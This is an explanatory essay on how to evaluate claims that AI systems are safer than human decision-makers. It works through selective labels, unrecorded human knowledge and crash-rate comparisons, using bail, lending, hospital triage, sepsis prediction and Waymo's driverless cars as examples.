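# "Safer than the human baseline": judging the claim when the humans knew more than the AI

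## What a claim to be safer than humans compares

Someone who claims that an AI system is safer than humans counts the errors or harms that followed human decisions, counts or estimates those that follow from the system's decisions, and finds the second number smaller. Developers and researchers make such claims about cars, medical diagnosis, content moderation, lending and the courts. Regulatory frameworks have also called on organisations to compare a predictive model explicitly with the practice it would replace, as Guerdan, Coston and colleagues (2024) note in *Predictive Performance Comparison of Decision Policies Under Confounding*.

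One such claim comes from a 2018 study of bail, in which Kleinberg and colleagues trained a model to predict which defendants would miss court or reoffend before trial, then simulated what would have happened if its predictions had decided who went free. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI in criminal courts, reports a simulated gain of up to 24.7% less crime (mostly missed court dates) or up to 41.9% fewer people in jail. The model used recorded facts such as age, charges and criminal history. The judges had those facts and also saw the defendant, so they could consider things that weren't in the file, such as a show of remorse or a gang tattoo. The judges may have done worse despite knowing more, or part of the gap may come from how the researchers estimated what jailed defendants would have done if released. To address this, Kleinberg and colleagues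 reran their simulation under several assumptions about the unrecorded factors.

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, found the opposite at bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin. They studied the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a risk score that many American courts use, and found that following its recommendations without a judge would have produced more wrong decisions than the judge made. The two findings can both be true because the algorithms and judges were different, and the Wisconsin study concerned whether to demand a cash deposit, a less serious decision than whether to jail someone.

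### The terms, in one loan office

Lending offers simple examples of the terms that any careful comparison needs. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) recalls consulting as a graduate student for a company whose human officers approved or refused small loans. The company wanted to know whether machine learning could improve its lending.

Each past choice by those officers is a *logged decision*, meaning a human decision recorded with whatever inputs and outcome someone noted. An entry might show that an officer lent a tailor $500 in March on a stated income of $900 a month, and that the tailor repaid it by June. The *human baseline* is the measured human performance that an evaluator compares the AI system with, such as the share of last year's loans that ended in default.

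An *information set* is everything a decision-maker, human or AI, could use when deciding. The officer could use the application form and a visit to the tailor's shop, while the model could use only the form. *Private information* is information the humans used that was not in the model's inputs, here the fact that the shop was full of customers. Other writers call it "unobservables", and D'Amour calls it "intangibles".

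A *potential outcome* is what would happen to a case under a given decision, whether or not anyone made that decision. If the officer turns the tailor away, the tailor still has a potential outcome under approval, either repayment or default. In D'Amour's notation, Y(0) is the outcome if the lender grants the loan, with 1 for default and 0 for repayment. A refusal was correct if Y(0) = 1 and mistaken if Y(0) = 0, but refusing the loan prevents anyone from finding out which.

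Lakkaraju and colleagues named this difficulty in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017). *Selective labels* means that an outcome can be observed only in cases where the human decision allowed it. A lender, for example, learns which of its borrowers repay but learns nothing about the people it refused. Repayment data can therefore be used to check who was right when a loan officer made a loan the model would have refused, but not when the officer refused a loan the model would have made. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, describe the same gap in bail and medical treatment. They warn that accuracy figures computed only from observed outcomes may misrepresent true performance, which becomes a legal matter where the EU AI Act requires "appropriate levels of accuracy" of a high-risk system.

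Missing outcomes would matter less if the officers had decided by the form alone, because an evaluator could then assume that refused applicants would have repaid as often as approved applicants with the same form. That assumption fails under *unmeasured confounding*, the distortion that arises when an unrecorded factor affects both the decision and the outcome. The full shop made the officer more willing to lend and the tailor more likely to repay, so approved applicants repay more often than refused applicants with identical forms would have.

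A thinner record leaves more room for such factors. Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022) describe what records typically contain in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*: income and credit history for a loan, current charge and past convictions for a bail hearing, and vital signs and medical history for a hospital test. They add that the borrower's choice also matters, since an applicant who declines the offered terms leaves no repayment record either.

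The last term is the *reference standard*, which is the verdict, test or later outcome that an evaluator uses to determine which decisions were errors. A lender might count a loan as bad after 90 days without a payment. The term comes from medicine. *STARD 2015* (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015), a checklist for reporting studies of diagnostic tests, defines it as the best available method for establishing whether a patient has the condition. It reserves "gold standard" for an error-free method, which most safety claims lack. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that studies of reoffending usually count new arrests or convictions, although many crimes go unreported and the number of arrests depends partly on police resources.

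### Six things to write down before judging a claim

1. **The decision compared.** A risk score becomes a decision only when someone sets a cut-off. People may also decide on grounds other than risk: a judge who imprisons a low-risk offender as punishment has not made a mistake of prediction. Bail suits these studies because the law in Kleinberg's setting told judges to consider only flight and rearrest.

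2. **The harm counted.** Most decisions can go wrong in two directions, and a system can reduce one kind of error by committing more of the other. In D’Amour's lending example a bad loan costs the lender and appears in its books. The refusal of a good borrower costs the applicant and appears nowhere.

3. **Which humans.** Researchers often take whoever is easy to get, such as graduate students or collaborators, according to *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026), which treats "human-level" claims as dependent on both the benchmark and the sample. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations of AI models, developers state how many people took part, their qualifications and how the developers recruited them. It also matters whether those people already work with a predictive model, as Guerdan and colleagues note that some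 do.

4. **What each side could see, and when.** The inputs have to be those available at the moment of deciding. A diagnosis that a clerk entered at discharge was no help to the doctor at admission, and the model should not have it either.

5. **Which cases the comparison included.** Bossuyt and colleagues ask whether participants formed a consecutive, random or convenience series. A test's error rates are not fixed properties of the test; they shift with how patients present and which tests they have already had.

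6. **Who or what decided that a choice was wrong.** This is the reference standard, together with what any human graders knew when they applied it.

An invented example illustrates the list. A health insurer runs a phone line on which nurses tell callers to go to hospital or stay at home. A software supplier announces a model that "misses 30% fewer emergencies than nurses".

| To write down | The telephone line |
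|---|---|
| Decision compared | Send the caller to hospital now, or advise staying at home |
| Harm counted | A hospital admits a caller within 48 hours of advice to stay at home; needless trips do not count |
| Which humans | The line's 40 nurses on ordinary shifts, without software |
| What each side could see, and when | Nurses heard the caller's voice and breathing and could ask questions; the model received the notes that the nurse typed during the call |
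| Which cases | 20,000 calls from one year, all of which ended in advice to stay at home |
| Who or what decided that a choice was wrong | The insurer's own admission records |

Suppose hospitals admitted 200 of those callers and the model would have sent in 60 of them, which gives the supplier's 30%. The claim fails on the row on cases, because a nurse had kept every caller in the sample at home. In such a sample, the model can correct the nurses' misses but can't add any. The supplier's count leaves out callers who went to hospital because a nurse heard them gasping, though their typed notes look harmless. The model might have left those callers at home. The row on harm shows another gap, since a model that sent in all 20,000 callers would score 100%. The nurses also wrote the notes the model uses, so its results depend partly on their skill.

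### Three kinds of comparison

The simplest design compares the outcome rates of two groups that each really acted, such as crashes per mile for driverless cars and for human drivers. D'Amour uses "live" for systems like these, whose decisions were carried out and had consequences. The human drivers' crash count already reflects whatever they noticed, so private information distorts the result only if people used it to choose which trips or cases each side got. Random assignment prevents this. In Dane County, the judge received the PSA score at randomly chosen hearings, and the judge's rate of wrong decisions was the same with the score as without it. The trial had no group of hearings decided by the score alone, so this result applies only to a judge who has the score.

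Claims about a model acting alone therefore often come from a second design, which scores the model's hypothetical decisions against the outcomes of past human decisions. The bail simulation and the telephone line are both examples. This design is attractive because evaluators can run a model on old cases but can't have a judge decide them afresh. Private information distorts the comparison through the recorded outcomes, because the humans used it to choose the cases whose outcomes the evaluator can see.

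The figures that Ben-Michael and colleagues give for the 943 hearings without the score make the gap concrete:

| | PSA: no deposit | PSA: cash bail |
|---|---|---|
| **Judge: no deposit** | 510 | 195 |
| **Judge: cash bail** | 89 | 149 |

The judge released 195 people without a deposit against the PSA's recommendation, and the record contains what they went on to do. Another 89 people, 9.4% of hearings, were given cash bail against the PSA's recommendation, and nobody knows how they would have behaved without it. That outcome is also unknown for the 149 people for whom the judge and PSA agreed on cash bail, but because they agreed, these cases don't affect the difference in total errors. The unknown share that does affect it was small enough for the researchers to establish, from the range of possible results, that the PSA alone did worse on missed court dates and new violent crime.

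In the remaining design, experts grade both the humans and the AI. A panel might reread medical scans or moderated posts and rule on each answer. The grades then depend on what information the panel has. A doctor who acted on something outside the file will look mistaken to a panel that has only the file. In their reporting checklist, Bossuyt and colleagues ask researchers to state whether the people reading a test had clinical information, and separately whether those applying the reference standard had clinical information or knew the test's result. *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) adapts the checklist for AI. Where a later biopsy or laboratory result exists, it is a better standard than a panel's ruling because it does not depend on anyone's reading of the same incomplete file.

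### Two human baselines

An evaluator who recruits people for a comparison has to decide how much information to give them. A *matched-information baseline* measures human performance when people get only what the model gets. A *full-information baseline* measures it when they have everything they would have at work. The matched baseline shows who makes better use of the same inputs. The full baseline shows what would change if the system took over the decision, which is usually what a hospital or a court needs to know.

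*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025) uses a matched baseline. Its 21 physicians, from the United States and Britain, received the same opening description of each patient as the AI systems. They typed questions and test requests into the same interface, where a language model called the Gatekeeper answered them. The researchers barred search engines, partly because the cases came from a medical journal and the answers were online, and they concede that the ban may not reflect real practice. The design suits a test of unaided diagnostic reasoning, but it doesn't show how the AI would compare with a doctor who can examine the patient and look things up.

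Testing humans and a model on the same information can make the humans look either worse or better than they are in practice. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi write the model's prediction as f(X) and the judge's as g(X, U, ε), where X is the recorded facts, U is private information, and ε is noise, such as fatigue or a striking detail with little bearing on risk. A matched test removes U, which should hurt people's accuracy, and much of ε, which should help it. In laboratory studies of reoffending, ordinary people recruited online read short case summaries containing only relevant facts, while a real judge faces police reports, victim statements and unstructured clinical assessments. Small design choices also affect how well people do. In one well-known experiment, participants did about as well as a commercial risk tool, but they learned after each prediction whether they had been right. Studies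 without that feedback found considerably poorer human accuracy.

A full-information baseline avoids these artificial conditions but is harder to measure. Court records show what a judge decided, so an evaluator has to infer what the judge predicted, and outcomes are missing for the people the judge detained. Which baseline to use depends on the claim. The telephone line's supplier could show that its model reads notes better than nurses do by giving both the same notes. An insurer that wants to take the nurses off the line needs to know how they perform when they can hear the caller.

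## How human knowledge missing from the record biases the result

Imagine 1,000 patients who arrive at an emergency department with identical records, including the same age, complaint and blood pressure. To the doctor, 500 of them look ill and 500 look well, but nobody writes that down. If they all went home, 20% of the ill-looking patients and 2% of the well-looking ones would come to harm. Admission would harm 5% of either group, through hospital dangers such as infections and falls.

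The safest policy is to admit everyone who looks ill and send everyone else home. The doctor comes close to it, though she misjudges one patient in ten. On average her decisions lead to these harms:

| | Sent home | Harmed at home | Admitted | Harmed in hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Look well** | 450 | 9 | 50 | 2.5 |
| **Look ill** | 50 | 10 | 450 | 22.5 |
| **All** | 500 | 19 | 500 | 25 |

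In all, 44 patients came to harm. A developer now trains a model on the department's log, which holds the records, decisions and outcomes but not how the patients looked. Of the 500 patients who went home, 19 (3.8%) came to harm, compared with 25 (5%) of the 500 in hospital. Home looks safer, and the model can't tell the patients apart because their records are identical, so it recommends home for all 1,000. The developer applies the 3.8% risk to everyone, projects 38 harms against the doctor's 44, and announces that the model is 14% safer.

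If the hospital followed the model, 100 ill-looking patients and 10 well-looking ones would come to harm. The true total is therefore 110, two and a half times as many as under the doctor. No model restricted to these records can match this doctor, because the safest rule that uses only the records is to admit everybody, which would still harm 50 people.

The 3.8% is correct for the patients the doctor sent home, but the developer mistakenly applied it to everyone. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) expresses the difference in symbols. The developer wants P(Y=1|X), the probability of harm given the record X. Training on the log yields P(Y|X, D=1), the probability given both the record and the fact that a human let the case through.

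The comparison is still flawed if the model has to send home the same number of patients as the doctor does. The model would have to pick 500 at random, and 80 patients would come to harm, 55 at home and 25 in hospital. But the developer's projection from the log would be 44, the same as the doctor's figure.

### The size of the error

The true risk at home, for all 1,000 patients, is a weighted average of the risk for those who went home and the risk that the others would have faced there. If *p* is the share of patients the doctor kept in hospital, then:

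true risk = (1 − *p*) × (risk of those sent home) + *p* × (risk at home of those kept)

Subtracting this from the observed risk, which is the risk of those sent home, leaves:

**observed risk − true risk = *p* × (risk of those sent home − risk at home of those kept)**

In the example, the doctor kept 500 patients, of whom 450 had a 20% risk of harm if sent home and 50 had a 2% risk. If all 500 had gone home, 91 of them (18.2%) would have come to harm. The error is therefore 0.5 × (3.8 − 18.2) = −7.2 percentage points, the difference between the 3.8% in the log and the true 11%. Over 1,000 patients, the projection is 38 harms and the true number is 110, an undercount of 72.

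Rambachan and colleagues use the same identity with the sign reversed, and apply it separately to each set of recorded characteristics. A real department has thousands of different records, so an evaluator would work out the error for each kind of patient the model would send home, then average the errors. The error is small when the doctor kept few patients. If the doctor kept only 4%, and half of those would have come to harm at home, the risk estimated from the log would be too low by less than two percentage points.

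The harm rate for hospital in the log can be biased too. In the example, admission is equally dangerous for both groups, but in practice people who look ill tend to do worse wherever they are. If admission harmed 8% of the ill-looking and 2% of the well-looking, the true average would still be 5%. The rate in the log would be 7.4%, because most people in hospital are ill-looking, and home would seem even safer by comparison.

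The gap inside the brackets grows with the doctor's skill. The next table varies how often she judges patients correctly but keeps the number she sends home at 500.

| Patients judged correctly | Harms under the doctor | Projected harms if everyone goes home | What the model recommends | True harms under the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no better than chance) | 80 | 110 | Admit everyone | 50 |
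| 80% | 53 | 56 | Admit everyone | 50 |
| 90% | 44 | 38 | Send everyone home | 110 |
| 100% | 35 | 20 | Send everyone home | 110 |

The model is safer than the two weaker doctors, and the log correctly shows this. Once the doctor is right more than five times in six, the risk in the log falls below 5%, so the model switches to sending everyone home and the claim that it is safer becomes badly wrong. The developer would announce a 43% improvement over a perfect doctor.

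Gao and Yin (2023), in *Confounding-Robust Deferral Policy Learning*, give an even smaller example of the same effect. All patients again have identical records. Half gain 2 points if treated, the other half gain 1 point if the doctor withholds treatment, and a wrong choice gains nothing. Treating everyone gains an average of 1.0 point per patient. Doctors who choose correctly 80% of the time do better, with an average of 1.2. But the patients they treat are mostly the ones who benefit, so anyone who estimates the value of treating everyone from the log without allowing for this will get 1.6. If the doctors had chosen at random, the same estimate would be correct, at 1.0.

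### Why more records do not help

A larger log would make a developer more confident in the 3.8% estimate without correcting it, because the true risk would still be 11%. With 500 patients sent home, sampling error puts the risk between about 2.1% and 5.5%. With a million patients in the log and half of them sent home, the interval shrinks to between 3.75% and 3.85%.

The record does not show the risk that the admitted patients would have faced at home, and more admissions would not reveal it. Rambachan and colleagues show that, without added assumptions, the data allow a range of answers whose width does not shrink as the sample grows. D'Amour shows that the width depends on the share of cases that the people refused and the model would accept. That share was 9.4% of the Dane County hearings and is half of all patients here.

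Statistical reweighting doesn't fix this either. The usual correction gives extra weight to sent-home patients whose records resemble those of the patients who stayed. Here all the records resemble each other, so the weights are equal and the answer is still 3.8%. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* adds that such corrections assume each kind of case had some reasonable chance of going through, while consistent experts may never let certain cases through.

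Adding columns, as opposed to rows, would help this developer if one of them captured how the patient looked. Another fifty columns of past prescriptions and insurance codes would help only to the extent that they track the patient's appearance. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* describes a widely shared view that developers should nonetheless feed an algorithm all the data they have, because it will use whatever is informative and discard the rest. If no column tracks how the patient looked, the developer needs outcomes for patients of the kind this doctor keeps, perhaps from a more lenient colleague or a trial.

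### A panel that reads only the record

The developer might drop the outcome data and ask experts to grade the decisions. Suppose the panel reads the same records as the model and knows that home harmed 3.8% of patients and hospital 5%. Nothing in the records explains why the doctor admitted some patients and sent others home, so the panel marks all 500 admissions as mistakes, although 450 were correct. It also approves 50 wrong discharges of patients who looked ill. The panel therefore counts 500 errors for the doctor, who made 100, and none for a model that sends everyone home, which makes 500.

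Records can also make clinicians' care look better than it was. Researchers sometimes send actors to clinics as patients with a fixed script, so that they know what happened in the visit. *Impact of Unannounced Standardized Patient Audit and Feedback on Care* notes that, in other studies using such actors, nearly a third of the physical examination steps in the record never took place. A panel that saw only the record would give the doctor credit for them. *Concordance of care processes between medical records and patient self-administered questionnaires* found poor overall agreement between what records and patients reported about the care given, and warns that a verdict on quality can depend on which source the evaluator uses. A panel limited to the record will therefore tend to favour the AI where clinicians acted on things they didn't write down, and the clinicians where they wrote down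 things they didn't do.

The panel may also mark a decision wrong because it served a goal other than safety, such as giving a bed to a patient with nowhere to sleep. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023), a survey of the ways recorded labels fall short of what decision-makers care about, calls this "omitted payoffs bias".

### Scoring a model by agreement with people

Some evaluators measure how often a model makes the same choice as the human, without judging who was right. This usually works against the AI. The model that sends everyone home agrees with the doctor on 500 patients out of 1,000. A model that admits everyone also agrees on 500, although it would harm fewer than half as many people. Because the patients' records are identical, any model that sees only those records can agree with the doctor only about 50% of the time.

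The model loses marks when the doctor uses private information, whether she uses it well or badly. The send-everyone-home model disagrees with her on 500 patients. She was right to admit 450 of them and should have sent the other 50 home, but the model loses the same mark for each. A perfect decision-maker who could see the patients would score only 90%, losing a mark for each of the doctor's 100 mistakes. An exact copy of the doctor would get the top score, so agreement with her can never show that a model is safer than she is.

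### Leaving people the hard cases

Now suppose the hospital adds a camera, and the AI passes the doctor any patient who looks ill and decides the rest itself. It sends all 500 well-looking patients home and 10 come to harm, a rate of 2%. The doctor admits all 500 of her patients and 25 come to harm, a rate of 5%. Comparing the two rates makes the AI look 60% safer than the doctor, although both made the best available choice for every patient.

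A fair comparison uses the same patients. When the doctor worked alone, an average of 11.5 of the 500 well-looking patients came to harm, or 2.3%, so the AI's 2% is a slight improvement. Total harms under the whole arrangement also fell, from 44 to 35. Gao and Yin design systems that divide work in this way, sending people the cases where unrecorded information is likely to matter. The better such a system is at picking out those cases, the less we can learn about the AI or the people by comparing the AI's cases with the people's.

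### Human help in the AI's record

An AI can also get credit for work that people did. Suppose the hospital installs the send-everyone-home model but lets the doctor overrule it, and she decides exactly as she did before. Harms stay at 44. A manager might conclude that the AI is as safe as the doctor and dismiss her to save her salary. Harms would then rise to 110. Guerdan and colleagues treat people working with a model versus the model alone as a separate comparison, because the people still use context that the model lacks.

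Human help is harder to spot when it enters through the model's inputs. Suppose the doctor orders an extra blood test for each of the 500 patients who worry her, and each order goes into the record at once. The records now differ, so a model can reproduce her decisions, with the same 44 harms, by admitting everyone with an order and sending everyone else home, without using the test results. If the doctor weren't there, there would be no orders, and the records would be identical again.

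Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021), in *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, tested how well a model can predict outcomes from such traces, using billing charges from the first day of 42.9 million hospital stays. A bill shows that someone ordered a heart-enzyme test or an X-ray, but not what it found. The researchers measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random patient who had the outcome above a random patient who did not, so 0.5 is no better than random guessing. For deaths in hospital, their model reached 0.89, against 0.95 for published models that used the full medical record. For readmission within 30 days, the figures were 0.71 and 0.77.

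The comparison is rough because the full-record models came from two hospitals and the billing model from 973. It suggests that doctors' suspicions would be enough to come close to the full-record models' performance, but it doesn't prove that those models work by detecting them. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues also mention earlier research in which patients with abnormal white blood cell counts survived longer, on average, than patients whose counts were normal but came from tests at unusual hours. A test in the middle of the night usually means that a clinician was worried, and that worry was more informative than the test result.

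One check is to score a model only on predictions it made before the staff acted. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues did this in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024) for the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used tool that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. According to 2 Minute Medicine's summary, the AUC was 0.62 for predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis, and 0.47, slightly worse than chance, for predictions made before the first signs of treatment. Jenna Wiens, one of the researchers, suspects that some of the model's inputs reflect clinicians' suspicion of sepsis (University of Michigan, *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection*, 2024).

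Developers can reduce this dependence. The first version of the tool used antibiotics as a predictor. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the second version on 227,091 hospital visits. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 across four health systems, and from 0.80 to 0.90 when they counted only predictions made before clinicians first ordered antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* also reports little or no loss in most such checks.

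Some human judgement remains even then, because the definition of sepsis in Wong and colleagues' study requires that someone took a culture and gave antibiotics. If the model raised an alarm for an infected patient whom no clinician suspected, this reference standard would count that alarm as false, which biases the result against the AI.

### When the bias vanishes or reverses

An error arises only when both parts of the formula are present: the doctor must have kept some patients back, and those patients must differ in risk from the ones she sent home. The difference disappears if the unrecorded factor doesn't predict harm. Suppose every patient had an 11% risk at home, whether or not they looked ill. The log would then show 11% however carefully the doctor sorted patients by their looks.

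The error also disappears if the factor matters but people ignore it. In the first row of the earlier table, for example, the doctor does no better than chance, the log is accurate, and a model that admits everyone is safer than she is. The same would hold for loan officers who decided by the form alone. Statisticians call the unseen outcomes in such cases "missing at random". Liu and colleagues show that if outcomes are missing at random and every kind of case had some chance of going through, the log can give a single answer instead of a range.

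People overlook available information at varying rates. *Impact of Unannounced Standardized Patient Audit and Feedback on Care* describes a study of 400 visits by actors playing patients whose symptoms stemmed from their life circumstances. Doctors who missed the clues were more likely to order unnecessary tests and treatments, at a median extra cost of $231 a visit. Neither developers nor their critics can assume that clinicians used information merely because they could have.

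People may also draw the wrong conclusion from what they see. Suppose the doctor takes loud complaints as a sign of illness, but in this department the quiet patients are the sick ones. She sends home 450 high-risk patients and 50 low-risk ones. The log shows an 18.2% risk at home, and the error is 0.5 × (18.2 − 3.8) = +7.2 points. From the log, an evaluator would project 182 harms from sending everyone home, far more than the 116 that follow from the doctor's own decisions. The true figure is still 110, so this crude policy is slightly better than the doctor.

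The safety claim can be correct when the AI has more information than the people. Suppose a bedside monitor gives a reading that perfectly separates high-risk patients from low-risk ones, and the model receives it but the doctor doesn't. She still goes by appearance, and the log shows that she sent home 50 high-risk patients, of whom 10 came to harm (20%), and 450 low-risk patients, of whom 9 came to harm (2%). Both rates are correct for their groups because the reading captures everything about risk that the doctor could see. The model admits the high-risk group and sends the others home. The developer projects 35 harms, which is the true figure, so the claim that the model is 20% safer than the doctor is sound.

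The extra information has to include what the people used. An AI may read a subtle pattern in a heart trace that the doctor misses, but it still lacks what she learns from seeing the patient's face. The formula then applies within each group of patients that the AI can't tell apart.

An AI can also be marked down for knowing something its human graders don't. About 10 of the 500 patients who look well would come to harm at home. If the AI could identify those 10 from their heart traces and admit them, a panel that saw only healthy-looking people with unremarkable records would judge all 10 admissions needless.

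If a hospital plans to keep its doctor and give her the AI as an aid, it needs to know how much the AI adds to what she already knows. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) separates an AI's capability from its "informational overlap" with the human, meaning how much of its information the person already has. A weaker AI that reads the heart trace may, if the doctor uses it properly, add much more than a highly accurate one that relies on the same cues she does.

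| Situation | Direction of the bias | Whom it favours |
|---|---|---|
| People used private information well, and an evaluator scores the model on the cases they let through | The model's projected harms are too low | AI |
| People misread the private information, and an evaluator scores the model on the cases they let through | The model's projected harms are too high | Humans |
| The unrecorded factor does not predict harm, or people ignored it | None | Neither |
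| A panel grades people from the record alone | Sound decisions count as errors | AI |
| The record lists care that did not take place | The people's lapses stay hidden | Humans |
| The harm counted leaves out goals that people were pursuing | Justified decisions count as errors | AI |
| The score is agreement with human choices | The model loses marks wherever people used private information | Humans |
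| The AI passes hard cases to people, and the evaluator compares the two rates | The AI's rate is too low for a fair comparison and the people's too high | AI |
| People overrule the AI, and the results count as its own | The AI's harms are too low | AI |
| The model's inputs include traces of human suspicion | The model seems more accurate than it would be without those people | AI |
| The model's inputs cover everything the people used, and more | None, if later outcomes decide who was right | Neither |
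| The AI sees more than the people who grade it | Its correct decisions count as errors | Humans |

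## Driving: crash rates, supervised systems and replayed drives

Claims that a car drives more safely than people rest on three kinds of evidence, and human knowledge affects each differently. The first comes from cars with nobody in the driver's seat, such as Waymo's taxis, whose crash rates can be compared with those of human drivers. These taxis have Level 4 automation, meaning that the car does all the driving within set limits, such as certain cities or roads. The second comes from supervised systems such as Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, a Level 2 system that steers and brakes while a person watches and takes over when necessary. The third comes from simulation, where developers test software against a recorded human drive or a mathematical model of a driver.

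### Waymo and human drivers in four cities

The most thorough outside comparison comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compares about 50 million driverless Waymo miles with about 222 billion miles that people drove in the same urban areas between 2021 and 2024. It excludes motorways on both sides because driverless Waymos did not use them then. Crash rates are per million miles and include every crash a vehicle was in, whoever caused it.

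| | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate | Human rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Phoenix** | 28.2 | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | −76% |
| **San Francisco** | 16.0 | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | −35% |
| **Los Angeles** | 5.2 | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | −71% |
| **Austin** | 0.6 | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | +3% |
| **All four** | 50.0 | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | −68% |

Allowing for sampling error, the overall reduction is between 60% and 75%. The Austin figure means little, because one fewer crash would have changed it from a 3% excess to a 48% reduction.

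The hard part was deciding what to count as a crash. The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), makes companies report crashes that involve automated vehicles. Until June 2025, they had to report almost any contact, however slight. Human drivers usually have to tell the police only about crashes that cause injuries or damage above a threshold, often $1,000, and many don't report even those. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) estimates that around half of all crashes and a third of those with injuries go unreported.

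Teoh and colleagues therefore read the companies' descriptions of 736 crashes and asked whether a reasonable person would have called the police if the car had carried no expensive sensors or well-known company name. At least two of the three researchers had to agree on each answer, and all three discussed the cases where no two did. They counted the 159 crashes (22%) for which the answer was "yes" or "maybe".

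The result depends on which crashes the researchers counted. Companies reported 372 crashes of driverless Waymos in the study, and the researchers kept 64. If they had kept all 372, Waymo's rate would have been 7.4 per million miles, nearly twice the human rate. People driving the same distance would have had about 203 reported crashes, so the two rates would be equal if the researchers had wrongly excluded 139 of the 308 crashes they left out.

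Teoh and colleagues checked their coding against signs of police involvement in the companies' reports. Police were involved in 68% of the crashes they had marked "yes", 42% of the "maybes" and 16% of those they had dismissed. They conclude that they probably counted too many crashes. That is less clear than they suggest, because 16% of the dismissed crashes is about 92, which brings the total with police involvement to about 180 of the 736, slightly more than the 159 they counted. An error of that size would barely change the comparison, since Waymo's count would have to triple to match the human rate.

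### Waymo's own figures

Waymo publishes a comparison of its own, and Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026) reported the latest update in September. It covers 271.3 million driverless miles up to the end of June 2026, in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo gives these rates per million miles:

| Crashes involving | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
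|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| An airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| A serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The last row compares about three crashes with the 58 expected at the human rate. Waymo relies on police reports for serious injuries and marks a case "unknown" if it can't get the report before publication, so the serious-injury count may rise.

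Waymo builds its human benchmark from police-reported crashes and estimated mileage for passenger vehicles in the counties where it operates, excluding motorways. It then gives more weight to the parts of each city where its own cars drive most. Dense districts tend to have more crashes, so if Waymo's cars drove mostly downtown, a citywide average would understate the human crash rate there. Waymo also adjusts the injury crash rate for the 32% of injury crashes that NHTSA estimates go unreported.

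That allowance has a moderate effect. Dividing by 0.68 raises the human injury rate by 47%, so without it the benchmark would be about 2.6 and Waymo's reduction about 74%. Waymo doesn't adjust the rates for serious injuries or airbag deployments in this way. It concedes that a national estimate of under-reporting may not fit the cities where it operates.

The choice of area has a much larger effect in San Francisco. Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban region, including Oakland, and found 1.27 human injury crashes per million miles. Waymo's benchmark for San Francisco is 6.71, or about 4.6 without the allowance for unreported crashes. The two figures also cover different years, but much of the gap probably comes from which streets each one includes. San Francisco has the lowest human crash rate of the four cities in Teoh and colleagues' study, but the highest injury rate of the five in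 Waymo's benchmark. Waymo's own rate of 0.67 is 90% below its benchmark and 47% below Teoh and colleagues' figure.

Another mistake is to compare an automated fleet's rate of crashed vehicles with the human rate of crashes, which can make the fleet look worse than it is. Police-reported crashes involve an average of 1.8 vehicles each, so the crash rate is lower than the crashed-vehicle rate. Waymo gives the national figures for 2022 as 1.9 crashes, or 3.3 crashed vehicles, per million miles. A company's reports count its own crashed vehicles, so 3.3 is the right figure to compare them with.

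The RAVE checklist (Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation) collects advice on such problems. Scanlon published it in 2025 with colleagues including Teoh, Kidd and researchers who produced Waymo's studies. A central recommendation is to reconcile what companies report with what people report. The checklist also recommends measuring crashes per mile instead of miles per crash. Suppose one system goes 1 million miles between crashes where people go 750,000, and another goes 500,000 where people go 250,000. Both go 250,000 miles farther between crashes than people do, but the first has 25% fewer crashes per mile and the second has 50% fewer.

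### What can still bias a crash rate

Both fleets actually drove, so private information does not distort their crash counts the way it distorted the hospital's log. If a Waymo crashes because it missed a cyclist's glance that a person would have caught, that crash is included in Waymo's count.

The trips can still differ. Of the Waymo crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted, 48% happened on roads with speed limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of the human crashes. But 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of the human ones. We can't tell from these shares which side had the easier driving, because nobody has published mileage by speed limit or lighting for both. Crash rates are generally higher late at night, and Waymo says it can't adjust for this because its mileage data for people are annual averages. The cities it served at the end of 2025 also had almost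 no snow. The results therefore describe the places and conditions where Waymo operates, and Teoh and colleagues warn against applying them to future cities or other companies.

The mix of cities matters little. Waymo drove a larger share of its miles in San Francisco than people did of theirs, and the human rate there was low. Weighting the four cities' human rates by Waymo's mileage lowers the benchmark from 4.06 to 3.84 and the reduction from 68% to 67%.

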